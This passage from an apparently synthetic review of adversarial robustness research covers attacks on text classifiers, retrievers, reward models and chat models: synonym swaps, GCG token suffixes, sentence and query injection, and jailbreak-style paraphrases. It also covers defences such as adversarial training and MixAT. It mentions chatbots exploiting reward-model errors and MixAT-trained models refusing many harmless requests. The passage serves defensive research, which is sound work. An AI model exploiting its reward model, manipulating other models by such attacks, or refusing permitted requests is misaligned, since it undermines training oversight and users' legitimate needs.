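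A guarantee can also cover substitutions that change the correct label, because the proofs assume that every substitution in the table preserves it. If the table allowed "unconvincing" to replace "compelling", certified training would push the classifier to label both versions of a review positive, and the mistake would count as certified robustness.

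## Other kinds of attack and larger models

A developer has to choose in advance which altered texts to train on, so an attacker can use others. The attacker may search the same substitutes more thoroughly, take substitutes from another source, or make different edits, such as typos, inserted sentences and paraphrases. Training can protect against a new search method, as when Ivgi and Berant's online BFF training also protected BERT against a genetic attack they had not used in training. The evidence on new substitutes and new kinds of edits is less encouraging.

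### New sources of substitutes

A2T training made BERT only modestly more robust to WordNet substitutes, and the hull methods lost much of their advantage when the attacker had a different synonym list. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) tested GAversary, a genetic search that uses the surrounding words to choose substitutes. The table gives the accuracy of undefended classifiers under this attack and two older ones.

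| Model and dataset | Clean (%) | BAE (%) | A2T's attack (%) | GAversary (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, MR | 76.8 | 27.6 | 44.3 | 5.8 |
| BERT, MR | 84.2 | 36.5 | 59.8 | 19.5 |
| Convolutional, AG News | 91.6 | 73.9 | 82.2 | 56.9 |
| BERT, AG News | 95.1 | 81.6 | 82.9 | 73.2 |

A developer who tested BERT on MR only with A2T's attack would report three times its accuracy under GAversary. Some of the difference may come from invalid texts. GAversary changed 20.7% of the words in these sentences, compared with 12.0% for A2T's attack. GAversary also has no rule about part of speech or similarity of meaning, and in Singh and colleagues' published examples it replaced "figures" with "numerals" and "the" with "per". They report no human labels, and they measured similarity afterwards with the Universal Sentence Encoder, which Chiang and Lee found to be a poor measure of meaning.

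The results also do not show that attacks have become stronger since 2019. TextFooler had already cut BERT's accuracy further on both datasets, although it changed more of the words on AG News. Singh and colleagues did not include TextFooler in their comparison.

### Paraphrases and word swaps in Bangla

In *destroR*, Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on rewritten sentences protects against word swaps. They fine-tuned five pretrained models on four Bangla sentiment datasets. They then trained the models on paraphrases, on sentences translated into English and back, or on examples from all their attack families together. The table gives the share of correct predictions that each attack still changed after this training, averaged over models and datasets.

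| Attack | Trained on paraphrases (%) | Trained on back-translations (%) | Trained on all families (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 16.4 | 15.4 | 14.1 |
| Back-translation | 22.9 | 20.9 | 20.7 |
| TextFooler | 33.5 | 32.0 | 30.9 |
| BAE | 56.2 | 54.8 | 51.7 |

Training on all families gave the lowest attack success rates, but the differences are small and come from a single random seed. Training on paraphrases protected slightly less against paraphrases than training on back-translations did. BAE still succeeded more than half the time under every training regime.

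Ahmed and colleagues conclude that training against one attack also lowers the success of others, but their table cannot show this because they did not run the same attacks on models without adversarial training. In a separate case study, paraphrases changed about 13% of an undefended BanglaBERT's predictions, and back-translations changed 14% to 18%. For the adversarially trained BanglaBERT models, the averages were 16.3% for paraphrases and 23.4% for back-translations. The data and fine-tuning differ, so this comparison cannot rule out a benefit from the training, but it gives no sign of a large one.

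The choice of pretrained model affected attack success much more than the choice of training examples did. BAE succeeded 40.2% of the time against MuRIL, which was pretrained on several Indian languages, and 64.2% of the time against BanglishBERT, which is specialised for Bangla. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the difference to MuRIL's broader vocabulary of word pieces, but they did not test this explanation.

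### Retrievers, rerankers and reward models

The most detailed recent study of transfer concerns models that give texts a score instead of a category. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) trained a retriever, a reranker and a reward model. The retriever, a BERT model, finds passages in a large collection by comparing their embeddings with the query's embedding. The reranker, which has 0.6 billion parameters, processes the query together with each retrieved passage to improve the order of the passages. The reward model, which has 3 billion parameters, scores a chatbot's answers, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot.

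Errors are easy to define for these models because an irrelevant passage should not rank first and a bad answer should not outscore a good one. Tamber and colleagues used the following attacks.

- "Rudimentary" edits insert, delete or swap characters, or duplicate, delete or swap words.
- HotFlip swaps use the model's gradients to choose replacement tokens.
- Masked-model swaps replace words with a language model's predictions from the context.
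- Sentence injection puts an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage or a good answer, and succeeds if the score rises.
- Query injection copies the query into an irrelevant passage, and succeeds if the passage ranks first.

For the edits and swaps, the attack starts from an irrelevant passage or a rejected answer. At each of up to 512 steps, it keeps the 16 most promising versions and tries 16 changes to each. It can therefore try more than 130,000 candidates per text, compared with 2,000 in Ivgi and Berant's tests.

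The training methods mostly mirror the attacks. For rudimentary edits, HotFlip swaps and sentence injection, training makes a new altered copy $x'$ of a text $x$ with a single change, and adds a penalty if the copy gets a higher score $s$:

$$w\,\bigl[\max\bigl(0,\; s(x') - s(x)\bigr)\bigr]^2.$$

If the original scores 1.0 and the copy scores 1.5, the penalty is $0.25w$, where the weight $w$ sets the strength of the training. If the copy scores 0.8, there is no penalty. Another method, PGD, takes one gradient step in embedding space, much like single-step FreeLB. Paraphrase training penalises any difference in score between a text and its paraphrase. Combined training uses all the methods except paraphrase training.

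The table gives attack success rates for the reward model at medium training strength. The number in brackets is the average number of steps, with failed attacks counted as 512 steps.

| Training | Rudimentary edits (%) | HotFlip swaps (%) | Masked-model swaps (%) | Sentence injection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3 (98) | 95.3 (94) | 99.3 (49) | 2.33 |
| Rudimentary edits | 67.0 (256) | 88.0 (176) | 96.0 (71) | 1.79 |
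| HotFlip swaps | 73.7 (226) | 68.3 (258) | 97.0 (76) | 2.04 |
| PGD | 89.0 (148) | 92.7 (123) | 98.0 (66) | 1.99 |
| Injection | 85.0 (163) | 92.0 (142) | 97.7 (74) | 0.03 |
| Paraphrases | 92.7 (128) | 94.0 (118) | 98.7 (61) | 2.23 |
| Combined | 62.7 (276) | 64.7 (272) | 97.0 (83) | 0.03 |

Training on texts with one rudimentary edit more than doubled the number of steps that a rudimentary attack needed. The model therefore became more resistant to long combinations of edits that were not in its training data, which is evidence against a strict version of the coverage argument. The model also became more resistant to HotFlip swaps.

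Masked-model swaps are the attack closest to word substitution, and no training method did much to stop them. After combined training, they still succeeded 100% of the time against the retriever, 92.4% against the reranker and 97.0% against the reward model. But the attack needed about 30% more steps against the retriever and reranker, and 71% more against the reward model.

These success rates probably overstate the number of real errors. A conventional word-substitution attack chooses from a fixed list of synonyms, while this one can keep changing a passage until it is about something else. In a published example, the query is whether caffeine is a narcotic, and the irrelevant passage describes trees. After 113 swaps, the passage mentions coffee, detox and "craving coffee", and the retriever ranks it first. The edited passage is nonsense, but it is more related to caffeine than the original.

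### Edits and injected text

Training on edits often failed to protect models against injected text. For the reranker, medium-strength training on rudimentary edits raised the success rate of sentence injection from 21.1% to 23.0%, while injection training cut it to 0.2%. Injection training also made the reranker slightly easier to fool with HotFlip swaps, which needed 52 steps instead of 62. For the reward model, however, injection training helped against every kind of edit.

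Tamber and colleagues also measured whether robustness rose steadily as they increased the strength of each training method. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if every increase in strength brings an increase in robustness, however small. For masked-model swaps, the correlation with rudimentary training was 0.68 for the retriever, 0.53 for the reranker and 0.67 for the reward model. With HotFlip training, it was 0.39, 0.27 and 0.72, respectively. Training on simple typos and shuffled words thus transferred more reliably than training on gradient-chosen swaps in two of the three models. Even at the highest strength, though, rudimentary training only raised the number of steps needed against the retriever from 34 to 46.

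Combined training gave the broadest protection, but strong training with a single method could protect better against edits. The reward model with strong HotFlip training resisted all three edit attacks better than the medium-strength combined model. Rudimentary edits succeeded against it 30.3% of the time and HotFlip swaps 42.0%, compared with 62.7% and 64.7% against the combined model. However, sentence injection succeeded more often against the HotFlip-trained model, at 1.04% compared with 0.03%. Combining methods therefore seems most useful when the attacker might either edit the text or insert new text.

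None of this training reduced ordinary performance much. With combined training, the average benchmark score rose from 57.0 to 57.7 for the retriever and from 61.5 to 62.4 for the reranker, and fell from 63.3 to 62.9 for the reward model.

Attacks succeeded more often with a larger search, especially after training. With 8 versions, 8 changes to each and 128 steps, rudimentary edits succeeded on 72.2% of texts against the ordinary retriever and 9.3% after strong rudimentary training. With the full search, the rates were 99.7% and 78.0%. Someone who ran only the smaller search would have concluded that training had nearly solved the problem.

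A chatbot trained to maximise a reward model's score can learn to exploit the reward model's errors. Tamber and colleagues trained chatbots with ordinary and with adversarially trained reward models, then used a language model to compare their answers. In the 8-billion-parameter experiments, it judged the chatbots trained with the more robust reward models better in about 46% of comparisons and the others better in 39% to 43%, with the rest tied. This small but statistically significant advantage suggests that adversarial training also gives some protection against errors that arise without a deliberate attack.

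### Whether larger models are more robust

Larger models label ordinary text more accurately, so they might also make fewer errors under attack. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* tests this on classifiers from the Pythia family, in ten sizes from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and the Qwen2.5 family, from 0.5 to 14 billion. The tasks include IMDB, spam detection and judging which of two conversations is more harmful. The attacks add a short string of tokens, usually at the end of the text, without replacing any of the original words. The main attack, GCG, uses gradients to choose ten tokens.

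Without adversarial training, larger models were more robust on only some tasks. On IMDB, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no clear difference on the task of judging which of two words is longer. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on IMDB and the harmfulness task, but not on spam detection.

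Tamber and colleagues found similarly uneven results in a family of published reward models that, to their knowledge, had no adversarial training. Rudimentary edits succeeded 86.0% of the time against the model with 1 billion parameters, 57.3% against the one with 3 billion and 84.0% against the one with 8 billion. Masked-model swaps succeeded at least 89.7% of the time against all three.

Adversarial training had a much larger and more consistent effect than model size. On several tasks, GCG's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Five rounds add only 1,000 attacked texts, while a 50,000-token vocabulary allows about $10^{47}$ ten-token strings. In the 2018 IMDB experiment, by contrast, training on 1,000 adversarial examples had not made the recurrent network any more robust.

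However, the attack may be unusually easy to learn to resist. Every training attack puts odd tokens at the end of the text, so a model could resist them by giving less weight to the end. Transfer tests are consistent with this explanation. When the attack put its tokens 90% of the way through the text, large Pythia models kept most of their protection on spam detection and small ones kept less. When it put the tokens at the beginning, no model was reliably protected. A classifier cannot ignore synonyms in the same way, because they replace words throughout the text and often carry the meaning that determines the label.

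Protection also depended on the attack used in training. Training on GCG attacks protected models of all sizes from BEAST, a weaker attack that adds 25 tokens. Training on random tokens gave much less protection against GCG. It lowered GCG's success rate from above 95% to below 75% for small models and helped larger models less.

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more computation overall because each round required more. At every model size tested, an attacker could maintain the same success rate while increasing computation more slowly than the defender. This advantage shrank as models grew. The paper suggests that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues beyond the sizes tested.

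There is less evidence on whether larger models are more robust to word substitutions. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* cites a 2024 study, *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models*, that found some improvement with size under a substitution attack. The experiments in *Scaling Trends* cannot confirm this because none of their attacks substitutes words.

### Combining paraphrases with changes to embeddings

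*MixAT* (2025) applies adversarial training to large models that write answers. Here the attacker wants a harmful answer, and the developer wants the model to refuse. The method rewrites a harmful request as a persuasive paraphrase and then searches for a damaging change to the paraphrase's embeddings. If $R(x)$ is the set of paraphrases of request $x$, training covers points from the region

$$\{\,x' + \delta : x' \in R(x),\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \varepsilon\,\}.$$

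Each paraphrase therefore has its own small ball of embedding changes around it. By default, half the training batches use paraphrases and half use the original requests, and training changes the embeddings in both.

The next table gives the share of 40 harmful requests that produced a harmful answer when made directly or with at least one of six attacks.

| Training | Zephyr, 7 billion (%) | Llama 3, 8 billion (%) | Qwen2.5, 14 billion (%) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion (%) |
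|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 100.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Embedding changes only | 67.5 | 82.5 | 92.5 | 82.5 |
| Paraphrases only | 77.5 | 70.0 | 85.0 | 100.0 |
| Both, applied separately | 22.5 | 37.5 | not tested | not tested |
| Embedding changes to paraphrases | 15.0 | 25.0 | 15.0 | 7.5 |

Either method alone left most requests vulnerable to at least one attack, while the two together protected most of them. Applying the embedding changes to the paraphrases worked better than using the two methods separately, although a 7.5-point difference is only three of the 40 requests. The text of *MixAT* gives 12.5% for Zephyr, but its table gives 15.0%, a difference of one request.

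The protection extended to GCG, an attack not used in the main training. GCG's success rate fell from 85.0% to 12.5% on Zephyr and from 47.5% to 22.5% on Llama 3. Adding some GCG examples to the training reduced both rates to 2.5%, but increased training time on one processor from about 2 hours to 13–16 hours.

Two of these findings have parallels in text classification. Zhu, Gu and colleagues also combined altered texts with embedding changes, and found that BERT was more robust with both than with embedding changes alone. *MixAT* compares examples generated once against the base model with examples generated during training. When the examples were fixed, the share of requests that at least one attack could exploit rose from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama 3. This matches Ivgi and Berant's finding that online augmentation protects better than offline.

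The size of the gains does not transfer as easily to text classifiers, because part of *MixAT*'s protection seems to come from extra refusals. A model can avoid every harmful answer by refusing all requests, but a film-review classifier cannot become robust by calling every review positive. Of 250 harmless requests, the undefended models each complied with at least 98%. After *MixAT* training, compliance was 74.0% for Zephyr and between 40.0% and 47.2% for the other three models. Paraphrase training alone kept Zephyr at 94.0% and the largest Qwen2.5 model at 92.0%, but protected them far less.

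### Safety classifiers

Attackers usually want a moderation classifier to pass a harmful text as safe. A classifier that flags every text would resist all such attacks but be useless, just like a model that refuses every request. Tests of adversarial training for moderation therefore need to report how many harmless texts the classifier flags, including those with unusual wording.

The harmfulness task in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* resembles moderation, but the classifier only has to decide which of two conversations is less harmful. No model reached 75% accuracy even on clean data. The attack success rates include only examples that the model labelled correctly before the attack, so a model with a success rate below 5% would still misclassify more than a quarter of all examples.

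Tamber and colleagues' reward models also have to recognise unsafe answers. In one published example, an unsafe answer outscored a refusal after 195 masked-model swaps. But the swaps had introduced a warning that such content is illegal, so the altered answer may have deserved a somewhat higher score than the original. For safety classifiers, as for film reviews, someone has to check that the attack hasn't changed the correct label.

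These studies leave conventional word substitutions largely untested on larger models. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* attacks by adding tokens, *MixAT* uses paraphrases and other attacks on requests, and Tamber and colleagues used a masked language model instead of a synonym list. Tamber and colleagues also showed an injection example against OpenAI's GPT-5.1, but no word substitutions, partly because their search needs the model's output probabilities. It is therefore a conjecture that ADA would protect a large moderation model against synonym substitutions. A useful test would be to attack the same model with a fixed synonym list before and after ADA, have people check the labels, and repeat the attack with synonyms from another source.
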